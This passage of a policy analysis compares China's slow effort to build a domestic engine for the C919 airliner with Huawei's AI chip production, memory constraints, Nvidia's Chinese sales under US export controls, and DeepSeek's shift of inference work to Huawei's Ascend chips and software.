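COMAC restarted its application for European approval of the C919 in November 2023 (Fortune 2024). In April 2025 Florian Guillermet, the head of the European regulator, said that approval would not come before 2028 (Air Data News). European test pilots were finishing their flights in July 2026 and had found no major hardware risks, but there was still no date for a decision (Chen 2026, *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet*).

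Chinese airlines also resisted the aircraft at first. In 2010 each of the three largest committed to buying only five. By 2020 COMAC had announced 1,065 orders, but CSIS could confirm only 148. The three airlines later ordered 100 each. The government has leverage over them because the regulator approves every aircraft purchase and the state appoints the airlines' chief executives. In March 2026 Chinese airlines were flying 219 COMAC jets of all types, less than 5 per cent of their combined fleet of COMAC, Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

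The airlines do use the C919s they have. Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026) reports that each C919 averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of the year, compared with 3.7 for the A320. The figures come from the data company Flight Master, and the C919 fleet is small and new.

RAND's *China Faces Several Obstacles to Building Successful Domestic Commercial Aircraft Industry* (2014) advised Beijing to give up its plan for a national champion and build small aircraft for private and charter flights instead. Forty-three airliners in nearly four years is a weak result, but more than the sceptical suppliers expected.

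### The LEAP and the CJ-1000A

CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French company Safran, makes the C919's engine, the LEAP-1C. Beijing tried to bring production to China. In December 2009 CFM and an AVIC subsidiary signed a memorandum on assembling and testing the engine in Shanghai. The Chinese partner hoped to start building engines for the C919 there in 2016, and RAND took these to be locally made LEAPs. But in 2025 COMAC was still importing finished engines.

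China has been developing its own engine for the C919, the CJ-1000A, since 2011. The developer, now part of the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC), completed the first engine in late 2017 and ran it in May 2018, according to AirInsight. AECC has since tested the engine in flight on a Y-20 military transport. According to The Straits Times' *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine*, fitting it to the C919 would be harder because COMAC would have to redesign the engine control system.

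By late 2026 AECC had finished most of the certification tests, which cover conditions such as icing, heavy rain and bird strikes. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), relaying a South China Morning Post story, reports that a source at the Chinese certification authority expected approval in 2027 or 2028. COMAC would then have to test the C919 again before airlines could use the engine, including the loads on its structure and the airflow over its wings, because a new engine is a major change to an approved aircraft. ITIF puts the earliest mass production at 2030 and doubts that the engine will be in wide use before the mid-2030s.

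AECC's target is for the CJ-1000A to use 7 per cent less fuel than the LEAP-1C. That looks ambitious, because AirInsight's *CJ-1000A* (2025) described the engine's fan size and bypass ratio as conservative beside the LEAP's. A higher bypass ratio, which means more air flows around the engine's core relative to the air flowing through it, usually saves fuel. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, said the aim was to give China a secure supply and airlines more choice, without fully replacing imports.

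### The suspension of engine licences in 2025

At the end of May 2025, Washington suspended some of the licences that let American companies supply COMAC, including those for the LEAP-1C engine (Goytia, 2025, *US Halts Aviation Exports to China's COMAC, Impacting C919 Plans*). According to The Air Current, the suspension lasted about five weeks and also stopped Honeywell and RTX from supplying parts for the C919 and the ARJ21, now called the C909.

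On 3 July the US government told GE that it could resume shipping engines to China. Reuters' *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* (2025) described this as part of a deal in which China would resume deliveries of rare-earth magnets. Beijing got its engines back by withholding magnets that American manufacturers needed. GE confirmed on 7 July that deliveries had resumed (Bruno, *GE Confirms Engines Again Delivered To China*).

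AVweb expected the suspension to have little effect on C919 production but reported that analysts thought China would speed up its own engine research. The published date for certifying the engine has not moved earlier since. Before the suspension, Perrett's *AECC Aiming To Certify C919 Engine In 2027* cited an industry source who said AECC was aiming for 2027 and would probably miss the date. In late 2026, certification was expected in 2027 or 2028. According to Lee's *China's C919 jet to be more home-grown with a domestically made engine*, AECC had also said before the suspension that it was expediting certification. No public figures show that it spent more on the engine afterwards.

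A lack of visible change after 17 months is weak evidence. The engine was already in certification, where the tests still have to be done even if extra money buys more test engines. A response would be easier to see in projects still at the design stage, or in the number of spare LEAPs COMAC keeps.

The tension between the two governments may have affected production more than research. *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, an analysis by the aviation research company CAPA, reports that COMAC's deliveries of all types fell 35 per cent in 2026 and attributes this to restricted access to Western engines and avionics. It also notes that COMAC's programmes are still maturing, which could have slowed production even with a reliable supply of parts.

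### Did foreign engines remove the pressure?

Easy access to the LEAP may explain why China still has no engine of its own for the C919. The timing offers some support, since COMAC had already chosen the LEAP when work on the CJ-1000A began, two years after the airliner was announced. The choice was then hard to reverse because, as CSIS notes, a manufacturer that changes a supplier after certification has to certify the design again. This lock-in comes from safety rules, rather than from code and skills as it does with AI chips.

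Buying the LEAP engine did not seem to satisfy the Chinese state, however. In October 2018 American prosecutors charged ten people with conspiring to steal aerospace secrets from 13 Western companies. According to ITIF, the security company CrowdStrike had tracked a China-based group that attacked several C919 suppliers between 2010 and 2015. Officials would have had little reason to support such a campaign if they were content to keep buying engines.

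China also prepared for sanctions long before 2025. It had planned to use a Pratt & Whitney engine in a helicopter it was developing with the European company Eurocopter. It then began working on a replacement engine with a French company, reportedly in case Washington imposed sanctions once the Chinese military adopted the helicopter.

Military engines are a useful comparison because Western governments have not sold them to China since restricting arms exports in 1989. Chinese engineers had strong reasons to develop replacements, yet many Chinese fighters still flew on Russian engines in the 2010s. China could still buy from Russia, which reduced the pressure to build its own engines. Even so, the case suggests that losing access to Western engines did not quickly lead to good Chinese ones.

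### The difficulty of engines and certification

The other explanation is that large aircraft and engines are very hard to make, whatever a government does about imports. COMAC was not short of money. CSIS estimated that the company had received between $49 billion and $72 billion in state-related support by 2020. ITIF describes the higher figure as subsidies, but most of it was loans and bonds, and CSIS reached it by assuming that COMAC had kept borrowing at its earlier pace.

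The ARJ21 is the best evidence that certification is difficult in itself. American companies supplied its engines and most of its main systems, and Ukrainian engineers designed its wings. A lack of Chinese engines therefore cannot explain why it took about seven years to get from first flight to first delivery. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a newspaper linked to China's science ministry included airworthiness standards in a 2018 list of 35 key technologies that China had to master.

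Experience matters in engines too. CFM first ran a LEAP in September 2013 and had the first version certified by November 2015. The CJ-1000A will need at least nine years to get from first run to certification. CFM already had suppliers and test data from decades of work on earlier engines. Aboulafia (2025), an aviation analyst who testified to a US congressional commission, thought China was still far from independence in aircraft systems, especially engines, despite progress through joint ventures and probably through theft.

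Low sales make it harder to gain that experience. Manufacturers sell only about 1,500 large jets a year worldwide. In 1936 an American aircraft engineer proposed that the labour needed per aircraft falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, the same rate Irwin and Klenow later found for the cost of memory chips. Airbus has delivered more than 12,000 jets of the A320 family, about eight more doublings than COMAC's 43 C919s. If the first jet of each type had taken the same labour and the rule held, a C919 would now take about six times as much labour as an A320. The real gap is probably smaller because learning slows in old programmes and COMAC started with modern tools.

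CSIS's *Industrial Policy Without Illusions* contrasts aviation with electric cars, where China succeeded despite much waste. A carmaker can sell an imperfect model, learn from its customers and soon replace it, but an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before its first sale and may then sell the same design for decades.

The difficulty of the work explains more of the delay than access to foreign engines does, since the ARJ21 was late even with foreign engines and Chinese fighter engines were slow to improve without Western supplies. Access may still have reduced the urgency and funding of the CJ-1000A in its early years. But if COMAC had refused the LEAP to create demand for a Chinese engine, it would have had no C919 to deliver until about 2030 and would have missed several years of experience in building the aircraft, supporting airlines and dealing with regulators.

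This helps to explain why ITIF supported sales of the H200, because it thought denial would help Huawei, yet suggests that Washington and its allies could cut COMAC off from foreign engines. Huawei already makes a chip that many customers can use, whereas COMAC has no approved alternative to the LEAP. On this reasoning, denial builds up a domestic supplier only if its product is close enough to the foreign one to take over the orders.

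AI chips are easier to replace than jet engines in two respects. ByteDance can try Huawei's chips on a single task without a regulator's approval, and go back to Nvidia's if they fail. Huawei also sells AI chips in the hundreds of thousands, which gives it far more production experience than AECC can get from an engine for a few dozen airliners a year. The closest parallel is that foreign governments let GE and Safran sell finished engines but protected the technology for making them, as Washington has done with AI chips. Four decades of co-production and supplier terms gave China wing production, assembly lines and a working airliner, but not an engine for it.

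## Chip output, sales and software use in China since 2022

Huawei was already shipping hundreds of thousands of AI chips when Washington reopened H200 sales to China, whereas COMAC has no approved Chinese engine for its airliner. Imports can take orders away from Huawei only if it has chips left to sell, and in late 2026 it appeared to have none.

### Buyers waiting for domestic chips

Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the Malaysian bank Maybank, said that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*, Straits Times, 25 November). Huawei had admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The waiting time is better evidence of a shortage of the latest chips than SMIC's capacity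 use, which probably covers all its factories, including the many that make older kinds of chip.

Price rises also suggest that demand was strong. The Russian news site CNews reported in September that Chinese companies had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 per cent in two months. It attributed the increases to the rising cost of memory, so buyers were not necessarily outbidding each other, but a chipmaker with unsold stock would have found it hard to pass on such an increase.

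The November restrictions on foreign data centres will probably lengthen the queue. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that these centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected that supply to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The increase of 1.8 million is about twice the computing power of all the chips that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates Huawei will make in 2026. Even if Chinese firms installed every H200 that Washington's ceiling allows, about 850,000 chips that are each about as fast as an H100, they would not make up for that growth if it were lost.

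However, this shortage exists while access to Nvidia's chips is restricted. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so some of the firms waiting for Huawei's chips would buy from Nvidia instead if it could sell freely. The waiting times are good evidence that a few hundred thousand H200s would take little business from Huawei, but poor evidence about the effect of unlimited sales.

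### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its output of AI chips, and outside estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire collected several of them in December 2025 and made his own middle and high estimates. JP Morgan's analysts estimated the number of dies rather than finished chips, according to the hardware site 3DTested. Epoch AI estimated output for 2025 and 2026, and The Decoder reported SemiAnalysis's forecast.

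| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| JP Morgan, dies from Chinese factories | 600,000–650,000 | 800,000–850,000 |

JP Morgan's figure of 600,000 to 650,000 dies is closer to the lower estimates than it looks, because Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies. That many dies would make at most 325,000 of these chips. The higher estimates also include chips that Huawei built around foreign dies.

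The close agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI, according to its methodology, derives Huawei's volumes from outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's figure for Cambricon, the second-largest Chinese designer in most rankings, has a firmer basis because Cambricon's annual report gives the number of units it made and sold.

Many people who discuss these numbers have a stake in them. In ChinaTalk's 2025 podcast *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argued that American chip companies had a reason to exaggerate Chinese output, because Washington was more willing to license a chip if China already had something similar. McGuire worked on chip policy in the Biden administration, and low estimates support his case for keeping the controls. Even statements by insiders are hard to use. In the summer of 2026, a transcript of a private talk by DeepSeek's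 founder, Liang Wenfeng, circulated online, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* had to check his remarks about Huawei's systems one by one.

### Dies from TSMC

Huawei's sales up to early 2026 are almost no guide to what Chinese factories can make, because dies from TSMC could have supplied all the chips sold. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, The Decoder reported. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 of the older 910B, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in the Epoch AI article *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so these chips needed about 2.4 million dies.

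SMIC made some of the dies, and Huawei must have lost some of the TSMC-made ones in packaging. Nobody outside the two companies knows the proportions, and the growth in Ascend sales since 2024 could have happened with very little growth in SMIC's output.

The Ascend 950, which Huawei began to mass-produce in early 2026, is a better test because it relies much more on SMIC. Epoch AI notes that Huawei cut each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a fault. The smaller dies made the chip weaker, with a rated processing speed about half that of the H100, compared with 76 per cent for the 910C. Huawei's output would therefore rise by 88 per cent in 2026 in number of chips but by much less in computing power. If every chip in 2025 had been a 910C, computing power would rise by about 45 per cent.

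Huawei also sells the 950 in many versions, with different numbers of working cores and different amounts of memory, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan and Patel (2026). They explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target, so Huawei pairs weaker dies with weaker memory instead of throwing them away. A company with plenty of good dies would have less reason to do this.

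### Factory capacity or memory?

The main limit on Huawei's output may be SMIC's factories or the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called this estimate conservative and concluded that Huawei could get more than enough dies.

That conclusion depends on how many of the dies work. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million working dies. A wafer fits roughly 140 dies of that size. In the podcast, McGuire gave two sets of assumptions for Huawei. The generous set assumes that 30 per cent of dies work, 75 per cent of chips survive packaging, and Huawei's AI chips get half of SMIC's advanced capacity. The other assumes 10, 50 and 25 per cent, respectively.

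| Assumption | Wafers a month Huawei needs | Wafers a month available for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | About 5,500 | 30,000 |
| Pessimistic | About 25,000 | 15,000 |

Under the generous assumptions, SMIC has five times the capacity Huawei needs, so memory must be the limit. Under the pessimistic ones, SMIC could not make enough dies even with plentiful memory. Richard Yu's remark that phones and Ascend chips compete for scarce capacity suggests that the generous assumptions are too optimistic.

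The evidence on memory is more direct because Huawei has designed its products around the shortage. Epoch AI divided its 2026 estimate by the memory each chip uses.

| Chips in 2026 | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably ordinary memory, available from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | South Korean HBM stockpiled before the controls of December 2024, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
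| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the chips use no HBM, a third use foreign HBM, and only a sixth use Chinese HBM. The chips without HBM are for the early stage of inference, when the chip reads the user's input, because that stage needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

Even the one-sixth figure may be too high. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own from a source it had not named. If Chinese supply is smaller than Epoch AI assumed, either Huawei will make fewer 950DTs or it is getting more memory from abroad than anyone has documented.

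China's stockpile of foreign HBM, which once exceeded 10 million stacks, should run out during 2026. Epoch AI expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. Chips with Chinese HBM could then provide about eight times as much computing power in 2028 as in 2026, but only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. CXMT is expanding in response to American restrictions on memory, which the United States kept when it partly relaxed its controls, and allowing or denying H200 sales does not change how fast CXMT learns to make HBM.

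### The forecasts of December 2025

Compared with Epoch AI's estimates, McGuire's forecasts were too low for the number of chips and about right for computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips in 2025 matches his high case, which he included for caution and set at twice Huawei's reported target. Its estimate for 2026 is midway between his middle and high cases. Measured in H100s, his assumptions for 2026 imply about 630,000 in the middle case and 1.26 million in the high case, while Epoch AI estimates 880,000. That is under 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. McGuire had forecast under 3 per cent in his middle case and about 4 per cent in his high case.

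He also expected Huawei to have no chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. Peddie reported that Huawei now plans to release the training version three quarters earlier, though Huawei still has to meet that date. He also calculated what three million H200s would do for China in 2026. Nvidia's accounts suggest that Chinese buyers received between 110,000 and 140,000, too few to show whether millions of imports would displace Chinese chips.

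### Nvidia's share of the market

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from about 95 per cent to zero, but Wang of Hutong Research put its share for 2025 at 55 per cent.

Timing explains part of the difference. Wang's figure covers the whole year, and Nvidia made most of its sales early in the year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers purchased about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025, when Washington restricted the chip. Huang was describing legal sales after the restriction, when Nvidia's licensed H20 revenue was close to zero.

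Timing cannot fully explain the difference between Wang's estimate of 55 per cent and Huang's of zero. If Huawei sold 800,000 chips in 2025 and Nvidia was the only other seller, Nvidia would have needed to sell 980,000 to reach 55 per cent. Nvidia's H20 revenue in the quarter that ended in April was $4.6 billion, equivalent to about 400,000 chips at the average price Epoch AI uses, about $11,400. January's sales would not make up the difference. Wang's estimate must therefore either measure the market by value or include other products, such as weaker cards that needed no licence and chips that arrived through intermediaries. Huang's estimate excludes all of these products.

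The domestic share was much higher for 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* relayed a forecast that fits the sales figures. The H200s that reached China make up about 8 per cent of all H200s and Ascends combined in 2026, or 11 to 14 per cent of their computing power. Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China's AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025) had expected the H200 to win back 10 to 25 per cent of the market, so the result was at or below the bottom of that range.

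These shares exclude smuggled chips and chips in foreign data centres. Epoch AI's estimate of how many smuggled chips reached China is somewhat higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, though the ranges overlap. An estimate of chips physically in China would also exclude those in foreign data centres.

Huawei does not report revenue for its Ascend chips separately. If it ships the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs it planned for 2026 at the reported price of 50,000 to 70,000 yuan each, they will bring in 37.5 billion to 52.5 billion yuan (roughly $5.5 billion to $7.7 billion). Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in a single quarter. Cambricon is growing fast from a small base. 3DTested reported that JP Morgan expected SMIC to supply Cambricon with 25,000 to 30,000 large chips in 2025 and 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026.

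### The orders for RTX Pro 5500 cards

Chinese firms' orders for more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards are the clearest sign of their demand for Nvidia's products. Each card has a list price of nearly $12,000, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reported that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the Chinese orders for these cards, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. By November, orders had reached six million cards worth $70 billion, and buyers expected to receive only tens of thousands by early 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), a report from a small news site.

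These orders overstate demand. Firms that expect to receive a tenth of what they order have a reason to order ten times what they need, and orders that doubled within weeks suggest that buyers were rushing to secure a place in the queue. Even if real demand were only a tenth of the November total, it would be 600,000 cards. The orders also support McGuire's argument that Chinese cloud companies invested little in data centres because they could not buy enough chips, since companies prepared to order on this scale were evidently not short of money.

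### What happened when access changed

Washington and Beijing changed the terms for selling Nvidia's chips in China several times in two years. Each change is a rough natural experiment, because Chinese chipmakers should have gained orders or raised prices when access tightened and done worse when it eased.

| Change | What happened to Chinese chips | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: Washington restricts the H20 | Huawei's shipments rise from 507,000 in 2024 to about 800,000 in 2025 | Huawei had TSMC dies and South Korean memory in stock |
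| Summer 2025: Washington allows the H20, Beijing discourages it | No reliable figures for these months alone | Firms still had H20s they had bought earlier |
| Early 2026: Washington allows the H200, Beijing holds it back | Large firms order the Ascend 950PR in bulk, and its price rises 20 per cent | Huawei had just launched a chip that was easier to use with CUDA code |
| July–August 2026: Beijing admits a few H200s | Prices of new Chinese chips rise by up to 50 per cent | Memory became more expensive worldwide |
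| November 2026: Nvidia halts shipments, Washington restricts rentals | Shares of four Chinese chip designers fall | The same American rule made foreign factories harder to use |

Huawei's growth did not depend on the restriction of Nvidia's H20. In 2024, Huawei shipped more than half a million Ascend chips while Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China without restriction. Huawei's shipments grew by about 58 per cent in 2025. The restriction probably helped, but Huawei could not have increased shipments that quickly without the dies and memory it had collected before the restriction began. Chinese firms had also stockpiled H20s, so they still had a supply of Nvidia chips after Nvidia's sales stopped.

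Prices rose in summer 2026 just as H200s began to arrive, whereas they would have fallen if imports were displacing domestic chips. This is weak evidence against displacement, because 100,000 imported chips could hardly lower prices in a market to which Huawei alone was adding 1.5 million.

The fall in share prices in November is more informative. Yicai Global reported that shares in the chip designers Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads fell after the restrictions on rented Nvidia chips, with the first three reaching their lowest prices since listing. If investors had thought these companies mainly needed customers, the restrictions should have raised their share prices, as earlier sanctions did for the targets' Chinese suppliers. The four companies do not make their own chips, and an analyst told the outlet that firms with enough orders might still have to reconsider when they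 could get manufacturing capacity. Investors seem to have worried more about manufacturing capacity than about customers, but this is one event, and general pessimism about technology shares could have contributed.

Chinese chip designers' effort is harder to track than sales. In September, a month after the first H200 deliveries, Huawei moved up the schedule for its training chip. This fits Counterpoint Research's earlier prediction that the H200's availability would push Chinese designers harder by giving them a real product to beat. But Huawei's engineers had presumably started the design long before, when the company had no reason to expect the H200.

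### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Satellite images can help show whether chips are in use, which sales alone do not. Cottier and Bye studied satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger and judged that four buildings had enough cooling equipment for AI servers. They estimated a total power capacity of 286 megawatts for computing, based on the type and size of the cooling units. Three of the buildings showed signs of operation, including moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower.

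The working buildings at Horinger held an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger is among the largest AI sites in China, but this is about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

The images are independent evidence for the size of the site but not for the chips inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix of chips from the same sales estimates they were trying to check, assuming that Huawei installs chips four months after selling them. Moving fans also don't show whether the chips are training models or serving users. But a site that holds about 11 per cent of all 910Cs sold by March 2026 makes it unlikely that most of the chips are sitting in warehouses.

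### Training on Nvidia, running models on Ascend

Chinese laboratories have found it much harder to train models on Huawei's chips than to run them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicted that developers would prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

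Inference tolerates these faults better, because an operator can send a user's request to another chip when one fails. Even in inference, software keeps Huawei's chips from reaching their hardware's full speed. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports a figure well below the 76 per cent on paper, and Geopolitical Monitor puts the 910C at about 40 per cent of an H100.

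DeepSeek has since itself done much of the work of moving to Huawei's software. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of six of its tools. One of them, TileLang, is a language for writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's main calculations. Programmers who write kernels directly for CUDA have to rewrite them for CANN, but a language that supports both can spare them much of this work. Because the tools are public, small developers, for whom lock-in is strongest, can reuse work they could never have paid for.

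On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run a model called V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as the code from DeepSeek's live service. According to company figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), inputs averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Half of the requests received the first word of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

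DeepSeek also reported that each chip could process about 930,000 input tokens a second. DeepSeek's system had already processed 97.2 per cent of the input and stored the results, so the chip computed about 26,000 tokens a second from scratch. DeepSeek did not publish the same measurements for Nvidia chips or the share of its traffic that runs on Ascends. The figures therefore show that the 950DT works in a demanding commercial service, but not how it compares with Nvidia's chips.

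The same release helps explain the waiting list. DeepSeek estimated that a chip earns about 118 yuan an hour at its off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs around $20,000. At DeepSeek's estimated rate, a fully used chip would earn that back in about seven weeks, not counting the cost of servers, electricity and staff. Buyers who expect that return have reason to buy as many chips as they can get, from Huawei or Nvidia.

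Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's CANN software is. Shan and Patel, who ran their own tests on a 950PR, call it mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The two assessments may apply to different users, since DeepSeek has engineers who can write their own kernels and most companies do not. Neither source has evidence that a Chinese laboratory has trained a leading model entirely on the Ascend 950.

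DeepSeek's move supports the claim that scarcity of Nvidia chips builds up Chinese software. Shan and Patel describe a trade in which Huawei needed a leading laboratory to prove its chips, and DeepSeek needed computing power it could not buy elsewhere. If H200s had been plentiful, DeepSeek would have had less reason to spend its engineers' time on CANN. But the H200 matters most for training, where Ascend chips are weakest, and Beijing's condition directed it to that use. The RTX Pro 5500 is a greater threat to Huawei's software because it can run existing CUDA code for inference, the work DeepSeek has just moved. For now, Nvidia's shortage of cards protects Huawei from most of that competition.
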